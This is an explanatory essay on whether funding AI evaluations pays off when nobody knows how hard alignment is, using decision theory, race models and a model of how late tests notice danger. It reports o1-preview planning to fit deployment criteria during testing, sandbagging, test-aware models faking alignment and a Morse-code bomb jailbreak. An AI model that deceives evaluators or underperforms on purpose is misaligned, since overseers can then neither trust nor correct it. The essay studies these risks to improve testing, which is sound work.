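# Testing AI systems as a safety investment when the difficulty of alignment is unknown

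## What AI evaluations measure and why they are called a no-regret investment

An AI evaluation is a planned test or measurement of an AI system, or of its effects on the world, meant to inform a decision such as whether to release the system, how closely to guard it, or whether to write a law about it. Developers can't tell from a system's design what it can do, because its abilities emerge as it is trained on data and are not designed one by one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) observes that developers do not know what a system will be capable of until they test it, "and sometimes not even then".

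Much of the interest in evaluation comes from AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI. Its central technical problem is alignment, which in practice means getting a system to behave as people intend. Nobody knows how hard that will be for systems far more capable than today's. Present methods might be nearly good enough, or no method might be ready in time. People who disagree about this can often still agree to fund better evaluation, because they expect it to be useful either way.

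In *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, put "building out a third-party measurement and evaluation ecosystem" on a short list of "no regret" actions. Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its systems. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) had already urged governments to invest in measuring what AI systems can do and what effects they have. *On the US AI Safety Institute* calls for more money for the federal government's testing body, but wants its role to be nonregulatory. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, counts an ecosystem for evaluations among the policies that keep a government's options open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has similarly said that much of the safety movement's advocacy so far, including Anthropic's, has favoured policies that preserve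 options or give the world better insight.

Clark, though, was considering uncertainty about when powerful AI would arrive, not how difficult alignment would be. He argued that the actions on his list would help whether it arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He also asked whether they would be enough if it arrived in 2026 or 2027 and answered "almost certainly not", so a no-regret action can still fall far short of what is needed.

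### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when the testers push it to do its best. One example is Cybench, a set of exercises in which the system has to break into practice computers and retrieve hidden pieces of text. The hardest exercises take people days. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that called for research proposals on evaluation in early 2025, reports that British and American government institutes used Cybench in pre-release tests of two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

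*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This makes a failed test hard to interpret. The system may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. Getting a system to show its full ability, called elicitation, takes skilled people and time. The system may also be deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. Failure is therefore much weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability than success is that it has one, provided the system has not just memorised the answers. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, likewise criticises benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare systems, because they often fail to establish a true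 upper bound on what a system can do.

A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes a 2024 test of this kind, which Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, ran on OpenAI's o1-preview. The testers instructed the model to put economic growth above everything else, then gave it a scenario about strategies for urban development. The model reasoned that it first had to secure its own deployment, so it would choose the strategy that fitted the deployment criteria during testing and pursue economic growth afterwards. The test showed that a model of that time could behave this way, but because the testers had supplied the goal and built the scenario, it gave very little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

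Propensity tests have their own weakness, because a system may recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. This is called evaluation awareness. Testers still use these tests because capabilities alone do not determine how much harm to expect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, treats a dangerous capability as the hazard and the propensity to use it as what makes harm more or less likely. Propensities also include more ordinary traits. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured several, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on subjects beyond one's knowledge. It found that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in how well they did their tasks.

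A societal impact evaluation measures what AI systems do to people, jobs or institutions. For instance, researchers have published data on how people use AI systems and in which professions, so that governments can see where work is changing. In an "uplift study", researchers compare how well people perform a task, such as planning a biological attack, with and without an AI system. The result depends on both what the system can do and what people manage to do with it, so an uplift study is only partly a societal impact evaluation.

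*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. For example, researchers discovered only after one system's release that it consistently explained how to build bombs if the user asked in Morse code.

### What the money would buy

Supporters of evaluation usually want evaluation capacity rather than one more test. This capacity consists of the people, test suites, methods, computing power, access and institutions needed to evaluate AI systems well and on time.

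Test suites become less useful over time. Once most systems score near the top, a suite can no longer distinguish between them, and if its answers reach the public web, they may end up in training data. Evaluators therefore have to keep replacing the tasks and keep them secret. The methods are also immature. Small choices in experimental design can lead to very different results from two evaluations of the same system's values, and researchers still disagree about whether a test for "deception" measures deception at all.

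Access is a separate problem, because the developer owns the system. An outside tester needs enough access to test the system properly without being able to steal it. Ideally, the tester cannot copy the system's parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights), and the developer cannot see which tests the tester runs. Engineers know roughly how to build such a setup, but much of it has yet to be built.

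In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call on Congress to give CAISI, the US government's centre for AI evaluation, at least $84 million a year. An earlier plan from their think tank, the Institute for Progress, called for a staff of 184. Britain started sooner, and Bullock puts the funding of its AI Security Institute at ten times CAISI's. Open Philanthropy's grants were smaller, typically between $0.2 million and $5 million each. These sums are modest next to the cost of building AI systems, which is a large part of why evaluations are an attractive investment.

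### The argument from three scenarios

The reasoning behind the no-regret claim is clearest in Anthropic's 2023 strategy essay, *Core views on AI safety*, which divides the possible difficulty of alignment into three scenarios.

In the easy scenario, which Anthropic calls "optimistic", existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system supplies much of that feedback. The remaining dangers are misuse and the upheaval from automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the hard scenario, which Anthropic calls "pessimistic", the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced systems. Anthropic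 also describes a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world would have to halt progress while researchers look for a solution. That case also counts as hard here, since no solution arrives in time.

Sammy Martin's ten-level scale divides the same range more finely, according to which technique would be enough. At level 1, systems turn out well more or less by default, and levels 2 and 3 correspond to Anthropic's two existing techniques. Levels 4 to 7 require methods still under development, such as using AI to help people supervise work they could not check alone, or examining a system's internal workings for signs of deceit. At level 8, only theory worked out in advance would help. At level 9, researchers would have to abandon the current approach to AI, and at level 10, alignment is impossible.

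Anthropic argues that predicting how AI systems will behave even in the near future is very difficult, so a wide range of scenarios remains plausible. If making AI safe is easy, the right course is to carry on and attend to misuse. If it is of intermediate difficulty, the right course is a huge research effort, and if it is very hard, the right course is to stop. Because these responses differ so much, finding out which scenario is true is itself a priority. Anthropic divides its goal into developing better techniques for making AI systems safe and "better ways of identifying how safe or unsafe AI systems are". The second part would be useful in all three scenarios. It would demonstrate that the systems are safe in the easy scenario, be essential for making sure that the risk stays low in the intermediate one, and supply the evidence needed to convince everybody else to stop in the hard one.

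Most safety work is not a no-regret investment. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* points out that improving an inadequate training technique may do harm, because it makes systems more useful and makes them look aligned while the underlying fault remains. Whether such work helps or hurts depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. Evaluation seems to be an exception, assuming that it can distinguish between the possible levels of difficulty and that somebody will act on the results.

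Anthropic itself casts doubt on the first, warning in its essay that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In a passage on research methods, it adds that if a system appears aligned even on very hard tests, the world could be in a very optimistic scenario or in one of the most pessimistic, where the system is only pretending to be aligned.

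Passing a test may not help distinguish the easy scenario from the hard one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government gives the easy, intermediate and hard scenarios one chance in three each. It expects a system to pass a demanding honesty test with probability 0.9 in the easy scenario, 0.3 in the intermediate one, and 0.9 in the hard one, where the system detects that it is being tested. After a pass, the probability of the intermediate scenario falls to about 14 percent and the other two rise to about 43 percent each. The easy and hard scenarios call for opposite actions, but they remain equally likely. A failed test would have been more informative, raising the probability of the intermediate scenario to about 78 percent.

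Anthropic's answer was interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside the network, which it judged would make telling the two extremes apart "merely very difficult" rather than nearly impossible. The essay therefore supports investment in measurement broadly, but gives weaker support to tests that only observe behaviour. Martin's scale supports a similar conclusion, since evaluation takes the fewest resources and is most trustworthy at the low levels, where the least depends on it. Good benchmark scores are sufficient evidence there. At higher levels, the resources needed to verify alignment increase steeply, and near the top even long, realistic simulations of deployment combined with interpretability may give false security.

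### If-then commitments

A second form of the argument doesn't depend on any view of how hard alignment is. It is based on if-then commitments, which are promises, made by a company or under a law, that if a system has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and deployment or development must wait until they are. The level of capability or risk that triggers the response is called the threshold, or "tripwire".

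The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the tripwire is an AI system's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The notes specify a person with a college education but no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above, say, 10 percent. If a system can do that, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not deploy the system, or even keep it.

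People who disagree about when the dangerous ability will arrive, or whether it will, can make the same promise. Those who expect it next year expect to need important safeguards soon, while those who expect it in fifty years, or never, expect to pay for little beyond the tests. By mid-2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a framework roughly along these lines, though whether developers keep such promises under commercial pressure is a separate question.

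Open Philanthropy noted in 2025 that if-then commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and it worried that the existing ones were not mature enough. Evaluators cannot give novices a laboratory and an AI adviser to see whether they succeed in making a weapon. Instead, they test the system on easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology, and argue that a system which fails these would also fail the harder one. A developer can add a safety margin by acting when a system comes near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it. Even so, Carnegie Endowment accepts that it will probably never be possible to completely rule out that a system has the capability.

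*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing such commitments in 2020 might well have named signs of deceptive or misaligned behaviour as a reason to pause, and that AI systems have since shown, or nearly shown, those signs. People find it easy to agree on a distant threshold partly because it is distant, and they have a reason to reinterpret it once it comes close.

The two arguments also depend on different kinds of evaluation. If-then commitments mostly need capability evaluations, since a model's capabilities trigger the response. The scenario argument needs evidence about propensities, because in the hard scenario capable systems hide what they would do. Societal impact evaluations matter most in the easy scenario, where misuse and economic disruption are the main remaining dangers. Investing in evaluation can therefore mean funding quite different work, and a good case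 for one kind doesn't carry over to the others.

### Two senses of "no-regret"

In the strict sense, an investment is no-regret if it leaves nobody worse off in any scenario. Evaluation can't meet that standard, because if alignment turns out to be easy and no test result changes a decision, taxpayers have still spent $84 million a year, and a company that held back a harmless product while waiting for results has lost sales.

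In the weak sense, an investment is no-regret if it is worth its cost on average over the scenarios. Write p for the probability of a scenario, b for the benefit of evaluation in that scenario, and c for the cost. The condition is then

p(easy) × b(easy) + p(intermediate) × b(intermediate) + p(hard) × b(hard) > c.

Fist and colleagues use "low-regret" in something close to this sense. One of their five criteria is that a policy should impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks it prepares for prove unlikely. This version of the claim is the one worth debating, but it is much harder to defend than the slogan suggests. It depends on probabilities about which people disagree, and on the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is likely to turn out because someone learned something before making it. In the formula, b can also be negative. If a government allows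 a system it would otherwise have blocked because the system passed a test, the test has made matters worse in the hard scenario.

One objection is that evaluations can give false reassurance, because people take a passed test as stronger evidence of safety than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) considers it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of its time overlook important threats or fail to draw out what systems can do. Another objection is that capabilities may grow faster than anyone can build tests for them, so the warning arrives after the danger. The last is that evaluation mainly serves the developers, who have built their safety plans on it, as *Declare and Justify* notes, and who can cite a passed test as a reason to carry on.

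## When information about alignment difficulty is worth its price

Decision theory has a standard way to put a value on a test before anyone runs it. A person who must decide now takes the action with the highest expected payoff, meaning the average of its payoffs weighted by how likely each scenario is. A person who tests first sees a result, revises the probabilities, and then takes whichever action looks best. The value of the test is the difference:

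value of the test = Σ P(r) × (expected payoff of the best action after result r) − (expected payoff of the best action without the test)

The sum runs over every result r that the test could give. If the answer is larger than the cost of the test, the test is worth buying, as the weak sense of "no-regret" requires. An example shows how easily the answer can change.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government gives the easy scenario a probability of 0.5, the intermediate one 0.3 and the hard one 0.2. It can let developers proceed, make them invest in safety first, or halt the work. The payoffs are on an arbitrary scale.

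| Action | Easy (0.5) | Intermediate (0.3) | Hard (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 20 | −100 | 36 |
| Invest in safety first | 80 | 80 | −20 | 60 |
| Halt | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without a test, the government should invest in safety, which has an expected payoff of 60. If it knew the true scenario for certain, it would proceed in the easy one, invest in the intermediate one and halt in the hard one, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 82. A test can therefore be worth at most 22 points. Of these, 10 come from skipping unnecessary precautions in the easy scenario and 12 from halting in the hard one. Perfect knowledge adds nothing in the intermediate scenario, because the government would invest anyway.

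A realistic test is worth much less. Suppose it raises an alarm with probability 0.1 in the easy scenario and 0.9 in each of the other two. The overall chance of an alarm is then 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.5.

After an alarm, the probabilities of the three scenarios become 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. Investing is still the best action, with an expected payoff of 44, against 40 for halting and −15.2 for proceeding. If there is no alarm, the probabilities become 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and proceeding is best, with an expected payoff of 87.2 against 76 for investing. An alarm and no alarm are equally likely, so the government's expected payoff with the test is 65.6, which is 5.6 more than without it.

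The whole gain of 5.6 comes from the cases where no alarm sounds and the government goes faster. An alarm changes nothing, because the government would have invested anyway. Halting becomes the best choice only when the hard scenario is more than 40 percent likely, and the alarm raises that probability to just 36 percent. Compared with having no test, the government does 18 points better on average in the easy scenario, 6 points worse in the intermediate one and 8 points worse in the hard one, where a dangerous system occasionally passes and the government proceeds. Even a fairly accurate test, read correctly, is therefore no-regret only on average and can leave people worse off in two of the three scenarios.

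A different test could help in the hard scenario instead. If it sounded an alarm only in that scenario, the government would halt exactly when it should, and the test would be worth 12. A test's value depends on which scenarios it can tell apart and whether the best action differs between them.

### Good's theorem and its assumptions

The gain in the example could not have been negative, provided the government understood its test. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person never lowers their expected payoff by taking free information before a decision. Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the expected payoff rises only if there is some chance that the information will affect the decision. Skyrms found an earlier version of the idea in unpublished notes that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies another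 forerunner in a 1931 paper.

The proof is short. Someone without the information has to pick one action to cover every possible result, while someone who has it can pick the best action for each result, and can still take the original action every time if nothing better turns up. In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow compare this to letting each American state have the tax regime that raises its residents' total income the most. The national total can't be lower than under a single national regime, because any state could keep that regime.

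The theorem is about expectations, so information can still lead to a worse outcome, as when a bettor loses money because he listened to a racing tip. The theorem also applies only to information that costs nothing, and Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as costs along with money.

Skyrms also explicitly assumes that the person will revise their probabilities correctly, choose the best action afterwards, and know beforehand that they will do both. He further assumes that the test doesn't change the world or the available options. He illustrates this last assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up.

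The proof also relies on L. J. Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice. Skyrms shows that under a rival theory, in which an act is judged partly by what it is evidence of, a person may refuse a free look at the contents of a box. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false". Most of the philosophical puzzles probably matter little for a decision about releasing an AI system, but Good's assumptions that there is a single decision-maker, that the result is read correctly, and that getting it leaves the world unchanged matter a great deal.

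### When people misread the result

Suppose systems in the hard scenario recognise the test, as some systems already can in at least some cases, and behave well during it. In the example, the probability of an alarm in the hard scenario falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The government then sees a pass 66 percent of the time. After a pass, the hard scenario still has a probability of about 27 percent, and investing is worth 52.7, compared with 41.8 for proceeding.

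A government that knows about the problem will invest whatever the test result. It ends up with 60, the same as without the test, so it gains nothing. But a government that trusts the test as much as before will proceed after every pass and end up with 52.8. Testing leaves it 7.2 worse off, though it still calculates a gain of 5.6.

The test can lose its value if a government merely suspects that systems recognise it. With these payoffs, proceeding after a pass makes sense only if the test catches more than 55 percent of hard-scenario systems. Suppose the government sees an even chance that such systems recognise the test. It should then estimate the catch rate at 50 percent, the average of 90 percent if they don't recognise it and 10 percent if they do. That is below the threshold, so the government should not proceed on the strength of a pass, even though nobody has shown that any system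 cheated.

In its strategy essay, Anthropic recommends acting as though the pessimistic scenario may still hold unless there is sufficient evidence that it doesn't. If a government decides that passing this test is never sufficient evidence, it avoids the possible loss of 7.2 from a bad test but gives up the possible gain of 5.6 from a good one.

In Good's theorem, the thing under test has no stake in the result, but a misaligned AI system might. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models testing as a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned system and observes whether it complies. The system gets a payoff of 0 if the evaluator does not deploy it and 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment, so it has a reason to pass. It can behave well in testing and badly after deployment only if it can tell the two apart. The value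 of the test therefore depends on how well the evaluator hides that it is a test, as well as on how well the questions measure the danger.

Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which looking is predictably misleading even though nobody is cheating. A clock has no markings, and its single hand can point to any of 60 positions. At a glance, a person can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, they know that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so they wrongly conclude that the number is probably even. A glance misleads them about odd and even in this way wherever the hand points. If somebody offers them a bet on odd or even that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, they should decide without looking, because after a glance they will always favour the losing bet.

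The example depends on a disputed view of perception, on which people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Evaluators face a problem that looks similar but has a clearer solution. They can't tell whether a system passed because it is safe or because it recognized the test, but they can treat both cases as a single result and ask how often each kind of system would produce it. The government that got 0 instead of −7.2 used this method.

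Failures with more ordinary causes are probably more common. Ahmed and Salow cite John Geanakoplos, who showed in 1989 that Good's result can fail when people take a signal at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking. The government that lost 7.2 took its signal at face value. Wishful thinking is an obvious risk when a developer with a product to sell interprets its own test.

A result can also do harm by discouraging people from checking further. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses this for people who receive advice from an AI system and then decide how much more to investigate. Leaving aside the effort it saves them, advice can make their final decisions worse because they stop looking for other valuable information. In the classification problems the paper studies, under a common assumption about the effort needed to gather information, this can happen with four possible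 states of the world but not with three. The same could plausibly happen with a safety test if a pass led a developer to cancel an outside review.

### When the information reaches a group

A single decision-maker can ignore information that isn't useful, but this is harder for people in a group, because each of them also has to deal with how the others respond. The economist Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that information can then be valuable to one person but worthless to the group as a whole.

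He imagined a community of identical people who trade claims to next year's corn. Each will own 200 units if conditions are good (probability 0.6) and 80 if they are bad. If one person secretly learns which it will be, he can use the old prices to sell the claims he knows will be worthless and buy valuable ones. His expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns it at the same time, prices adjust at once and nobody can profit. They all consume the corn they would have had anyway, so expected utility stays at 9.54.

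Information can even leave the group worse off. In another invented case, two farmers know that one of their crops will fail but not which one. Both would gladly agree to share the harvest. If a forecaster names the unlucky farmer before they sign, the other has no reason to share, and they lose the chance to insure each other. Before the announcement, both would have paid the forecaster to keep quiet. Hirshleifer reached the same conclusion about a community of cautious traders, who would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded.

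Later economists have extended the result. Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, found that better information makes everyone worse off in certain markets where people share risks. *The Two Faces of Information* describes a more general trade-off, in which public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to insure each other. Public information can be undesirable, even if it is free and precise, when market insurance would have worked better than preparing alone.

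Hirshleifer's strongest result applies only partly to AI. It holds only if the information can't improve what people produce and arrives before they can trade. When he let people choose what to produce, public information became useful because it redirected their investment. Information about how hard alignment is would affect what developers build, so it could be valuable to everybody.

His treatment of secret information is more worrying. In his production example, a person who privately knows which investment will turn out worthless still makes it, because he can sell the claims before others find out. Everyone would have invested better if he had published what he knew. Similarly, a developer that keeps its test results secret could profit from them without making anyone else safer.

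Hirshleifer also gives a reason to be suspicious when people with opposite beliefs want the same information. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. Several owners are each convinced that their own horse will win, and each expects to make $90 betting on it. None would pay for the race alone, but they will gladly pay for it together. Optimists and pessimists about alignment may likewise both support testing because each side expects the results to prove it right. Their agreement makes the tests easier to fund, but it is weak evidence that they are worth the money.

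### When developers or countries are racing

Competition creates another problem, because information about who is ahead can change how much risk the competitors take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so careful teams are slower. The team with the highest score wins, and its probability of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety.

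In their model, suppose two teams each regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is one in three. If each also knows the other's, the risk rises to five in twelve, or about 42 percent. In this last case, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when the teams are close.

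In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let a weaker competitor sometimes win and got more mixed results. Countries that discover a large gap in their capabilities compete less, while those that discover a small gap cut back on safety. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, unless a small lead is nearly enough to decide the race. They cite the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

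People who are behind don't necessarily give up, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing exactly when the race would end. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. This was only a laboratory game, but the result suggests that publishing a capability ranking could make the developers near the bottom more reckless.

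*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the best argument for openness. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster. They can restrain themselves if each expects the other to respond to it speeding up. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain. Tests of systems that developers are still using only internally would therefore be especially useful.

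Fudenberg and Koh also find that the firms' behaviour depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The firms in the model know the risk, while real developers disagree about it. Convincing evidence that alignment was hard might therefore slow a race that nobody wanted to leave first, and similar evidence that it was easy might speed one up. The other race models concern knowledge of who is ahead, so the dangers they describe apply more to published capability scores than to evidence about the difficulty of alignment.

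### When the information helps others do harm

Getting information can change the situation it describes. Lighting a match to see whether it is dry uses it up, and publishing a dangerous finding lets other people act on it. Armstrong and colleagues use Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard" for cases where people would be better off not knowing something.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers published the gene sequences of Ebola, influenza and other deadly pathogens online at a time when terrorist groups were multiplying. The combination increased concern about who could obtain such knowledge. An AI test report could raise the same concern if it explained exactly how the testers got a system to help with a weapon. Developers need those details to fix the fault, but an attacker could use them too.

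In the worked example, the test was worth 5.6. A 7 percent chance that someone would use the published results to do damage of 80 would cancel that gain. The testers could reduce the risk by reporting the details only to the developer and the government, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the result or make anyone act on it.

### When nobody acts on the result

Hirshleifer wrote, "Information is of value only if it can affect action." Suppose the invented test identifies the true scenario perfectly, but the government has already decided to invest in safety whatever the result. The test then adds nothing to the government's expected payoff, which is 60 with or without it. The same is true if the government has decided to proceed regardless, except that its expected payoff is 36.

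The value of information also depends on which actions are available. If a government can require safety work but lacks the power or political support to halt development, perfect knowledge is worth only 10 in the example instead of 22. The difference of 12 is the benefit of stopping in the hard scenario, the one that worries people most.

In the model in *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on its findings. The paper gives a small practical example from a company that evaluated the AI agents it was using. Over about five months, the company received new findings every two weeks but changed its live system only three times. This suggests that its capacity to fix problems was more limited than its information about them, although it may have been saving its fixes for a few large updates.

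*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) argues that information about future dangerous capabilities is very valuable because so much money is going into AI. It also warns that competition between developers can undermine that value, either by preventing evaluators from building up the resources for good tests or by stopping people from acting on the results. More funding for testing addresses only the lack of resources. If-then commitments are meant to address the failure to act.

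### What the no-regret claim needs

Testing is worthwhile on average only if someone is willing and able to act differently because of a plausible result. The benefit must outweigh the expense of the tests, the losses from any delay, and the harm done by rivals or malicious users who learn from the tests. A government that cannot name a result that would change its policy has no good reason to expect a benefit from testing.

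People reading the results also need a reasonable estimate of how often the test is wrong in each scenario. The most important figure is the chance that a system in the hard scenario would pass. In the example, changing this figure alone turned a gain of 5.6 into a loss of 7.2. It is also the hardest figure to measure. Evaluators can plant known faults in today's systems and see whether the test finds them, but they can't sample far more capable systems that are hiding their aims and count how many pass.

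The loss from a mistake depends on what people use the test to decide. One last invented test raises an alarm with probability 0.1 in the easy and intermediate scenarios and 0.5 in the hard one. An alarm is now strong enough evidence to justify halting, while after a pass the government keeps investing in safety as before. Using the test gains 2.8, even though it misses half of the hard-scenario systems. If those systems recognise the test and the alarm rate in the hard scenario falls to 0.1, a government that still trusts it loses 2, entirely from halting when it didn't need to. The no-regret claim is therefore easier to defend for tests that can lead people to take more care than for tests that can lead them to take less.

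## A mathematical model of how late tests notice danger

A test result can improve a decision only if it arrives before someone has to decide. The formula for the value of information leaves out timing because it treats the test as a single event. In practice, developers keep releasing more capable systems, and testers have to notice when one of them becomes dangerous. Bova and colleagues built a model of this problem that is simple enough to work through by hand.

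### How the model works

The model puts danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. Each level y has a test sensitivity, r(y), which describes how well the tests at that level detect a danger that is present. Tests covering one full level have an 86 percent chance of detecting it if the sensitivity is 2, and a 39 percent chance if the sensitivity is 0.5.

The testers' estimate of how dangerous a system is equals the highest level at which any test detected danger. Tests above the system's true level always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the true level is T, then

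P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to T.

The integral adds up the sensitivity between x and the true level. The estimate ends up at x or below only if every test in that range misses. If a system has reached level 7 and the sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the chance that the testers place it at 5 or below is exp(−1), or 37 percent.

The model also assumes that test results carry over from one system to the next. If the tests at level 4 missed the danger in one system, they will miss it in the next one too, so rerunning them adds no information. New information comes only from new tests, or from existing tests for levels that systems have just reached.

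### What the numbers show

Bova and colleagues illustrate the model with a danger threshold at level 5 and systems that become one level more dangerous at each time step. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the figures they report. The lag in the table is the average number of steps between when systems cross the threshold and when testers detect it, counting only cases where they detect it before danger reaches level 10.

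| Test sensitivity | Threshold | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 5 | under 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 throughout | 5 | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 5 | 0.03% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 0.5 | 5 | 12% | 2.17 |
| 2 or 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 8 | 82% | 0.97 |

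The weak suite misses the crossing only 8 percent of the time if its quality is the same at every level. That rises to 41 percent if the tests for severe danger are poor, as they might be if nobody had the money to build them. If the threshold is at level 8, where testing is already poor, both suites miss the crossing 82 percent of the time, and good tests at the lower levels make no difference.

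A lower average lag doesn't always mean better detection, because the average excludes misses. When the weak suite loses its upper tests, its average lag falls from 1.55 to 1.27 steps only because many late detections become misses.

The chance of a miss depends only on the total sensitivity above the threshold, and the first tests there reduce it the most. Raising that total from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a miss from 100 percent to 37 percent, while raising it from 4 to 5 cuts it from 1.8 percent to 0.7 percent. This supports the no-regret claim where severe dangers have hardly any tests, but supports it less where they already have many.

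The formula also gives the safety margin a developer would need. To be 95 percent sure of an alarm by the time danger reaches level 5, a developer with the strong suite has to set the alarm 1.5 levels lower, at 3.5. With the weak suite, the alarm would have to be 6 levels lower, below the bottom of the scale.

### Two ways to fail, and the case for splitting the effort

Bova and colleagues identify two failures. In the first, testers underestimate danger by a growing amount. With constant sensitivity, the average estimate settles at about 1/r below the truth, which is half a level for the strong suite and two levels for the weak one. But if the strong suite's sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the gap grows from 0.5 at level 6 to 3.6 at level 10. The average estimate is then 6.4, so danger seems to be levelling off while it is rising as fast as before.

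The second failure is late detection, which happens when testers concentrate on the levels before the threshold and neglect those just after it. Putting nearly all the effort into severe dangers also works poorly. If sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6, the average estimate is only about 1 when the true level is 5, and testers have a 10 percent chance of noticing the crossing by level 6. Strong tests at higher levels will almost certainly detect it eventually, but by then people have had no warning that danger was rising.

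The paper recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests near the present frontier and tests for more severe danger. If testers knew exactly how dangerous the next system would be, they could spend the whole budget on tests at that level and just below it. But they have to forecast from earlier estimates, which were already too low, so the errors accumulate. Testers who look only for a distant threshold might have set it too high, and funders who see no sign of danger approaching might cut the budget. Starting late makes the problems with both approaches worse, because testers must build more in less time and know less about the trend.

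The model does not give the size of each share because it has no figures for what tests at different levels cost or how much harm a late warning does. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a more adaptive approach, in which testers stop once a result is precise enough and shift their effort to the limits of a system's abilities and to rare events. This could save a lot of money, since a single task in some tests of AI agents costs hundreds of dollars in computation. Like the model, this approach favours spending where uncertainty is greatest, but testers can easily overlook a danger for which they have no tests.

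### How competition starves testing

Bova and colleagues say competition affects testing because companies gain an advantage by releasing first, as early users attract more users. Companies that can guess a rival's release date have a rough deadline, so they keep testing short and predictable.

In the paper's simulation, spending on new tests falls quickly as the pressure grows. The estimates improve at first because early spending paid for tests at levels that systems have not yet reached. Once systems pass those levels, the tests' sensitivity collapses, and the estimates fall far below the true danger just past the threshold. People who judged the tests by their early record would have thought the dangers were well understood.

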